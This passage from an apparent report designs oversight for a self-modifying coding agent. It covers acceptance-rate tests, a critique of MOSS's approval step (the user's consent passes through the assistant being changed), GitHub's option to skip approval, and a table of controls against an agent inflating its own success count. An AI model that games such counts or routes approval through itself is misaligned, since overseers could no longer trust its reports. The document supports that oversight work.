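| The maintainers then merge a known good fix | Retire this version, and pay outside engineers to review ten of its patches before trying another |
| The maintainers refuse three known good fixes | Repair the channel or change projects, and draw no conclusion about the patches |
| At least one merge | Keep the version for another period, and report both merges and decisions |

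If the maintainers decide on only 16 of the 32 proposals and refuse all 16, the result rules out acceptance rates above 17%, but not a rate of 10%.

The rule seldom retires a good version but often keeps a poor one. A version with a true acceptance rate of 10% has only a 3% chance of 32 refusals in a row, but one with a true rate of 2% has a 48% chance of at least one merge. If the operator kept extending the test to 96 decisions, that chance would rise to 86%, so the end date has to stay fixed.

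### How MOSS handles approval and rollback

Some self-modifying systems already prompt a person for approval before they deploy a change. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people use through chat services.

MOSS collects conversations that went badly and has a coding agent write a fix. MOSS then replays the same tasks in temporary copies of the new version, and a coding agent scores the results. If the fix seems to work, the assistant tells the user, and MOSS waits for an "apply" command. A supervising program outside the assistant then swaps in the new version and tests it every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If it passes three times in a row, the change stays. Otherwise the supervisor restores the last version known to work, which it looks up in a separate record.

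Keeping the supervisor and the rollback record outside the assistant is good design. The approval step is weaker, because the user normally gives the command by asking the assistant to run it, so the user's consent passes through the system being changed. Cai and colleagues describe no separate login or signature to prove that the consent came from the user. The 90-second test checks only whether the new version is running properly, so a version that gives worse answers would still pass.

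In a case study, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. This result provides no evidence about human approval, because the researchers had the program approve the change automatically. They also used the same four tasks to develop the change and to measure its effect. An operator could improve the design by sending the approval request through a separate app, showing the result of an outside test, and asking the user again after a week whether to keep the change.

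### What the safeguards cost

The library design gives one verdict every 20 weeks, while a self-modifying agent could produce a new version every day. Delays like this put pressure on operators to remove safeguards. By default, GitHub doesn't run a project's automated workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that waiting for approval slows feedback on whether tests pass, and introduces a setting to let administrators skip it despite the security risk.

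The largest requirement is reviewers' time. At 30 minutes each, 32 proposals take 16 hours to review, and the known good fixes and second reviews add about five more. That is a lot of volunteer work to learn whether an agent can get 10% of its patches accepted. Testing for a 5% acceptance rate would require 59 decisions, or about 30 hours before any extra reviews.

A strict acceptance rule can also block useful maintenance. Park and Choi point out that a rule requiring a measurable gain rejects edits that only tidy the code, and changes that make things worse before they make them better. The operator could allow maintenance edits to the agent, but limit them to two per period because small losses add up. A person would have to read each edit, and the sealed test would have to show no meaningful loss compared with the best version so far.

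Park and Choi don't think an outside evaluator is worth building for a short, one-off task, or one whose finished product shows whether it succeeded. They also warn against fixing a measure before the operator knows what success looks like. An operator who can't afford the whole design should start with a separate account for the agent, a read-only collector and rollback. All three are cheap, take no reviewer time and block the most direct ways to produce a false count.

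### The finished specification

| Item | Rule for the library agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Merges divided by proposals that a maintainer merged or rejected, for bugs on the maintainers' list. A fix copied by hand counts as a merge | Judgement |
| Permissions | The agent files from its own copy of the code and can't approve, merge or dismiss reviews | Standard security practice |
| Identity | Maintainers sign each decision, including the exact patch, with a physical key | Judgement |
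| Log | A read-only collector writes a chained entry every day and emails the latest code to both maintainers each week | Mathematics and security practice, but untested in self-modifying loops |
| Query and report | The script stays in a repository the agent can't open, and the collector publishes the figure | Judgement, consistent with the outside-evaluator experiment |
| Isolation | A script tests reading and writing from the agent's account before each period and for every new version | Park and Choi used the reading test. The writing test is judgement |
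| Reviewers | The two maintainers, neither of whom works for the operator | Judgement |
| Workload | No more than two proposals a week, with rejection as easy as approval | Judgement, with indirect support from the approval-fatigue experiment |
| Persuasion | One account, 100 words per proposal, public replies only when asked | Judgement, with indirect support from the persuasion experiments |
| Second reviews | Every merge and a random fifth of rejections, without showing the first decision | Judgement |
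| Feedback | The process that edits the agent gets one verdict on day 140 and never sees the running count | Small experiments with simulated users and games |
| Choosing versions | A sealed test on old bugs, with rollback after a rejection | Experiments, mostly on games |
| Second measure | Faults that users report within 90 days, hidden from the agent | Judgement |
| Exposure and date | 32 proposals, at least 29 decisions, ending on day 140 | Arithmetic, given a 10% target |
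| If the count is zero | With enough decisions, send known good fixes again. Retire the version if one is merged, and otherwise repair the channel or change projects | Statistical reasoning, but no test of the whole procedure |
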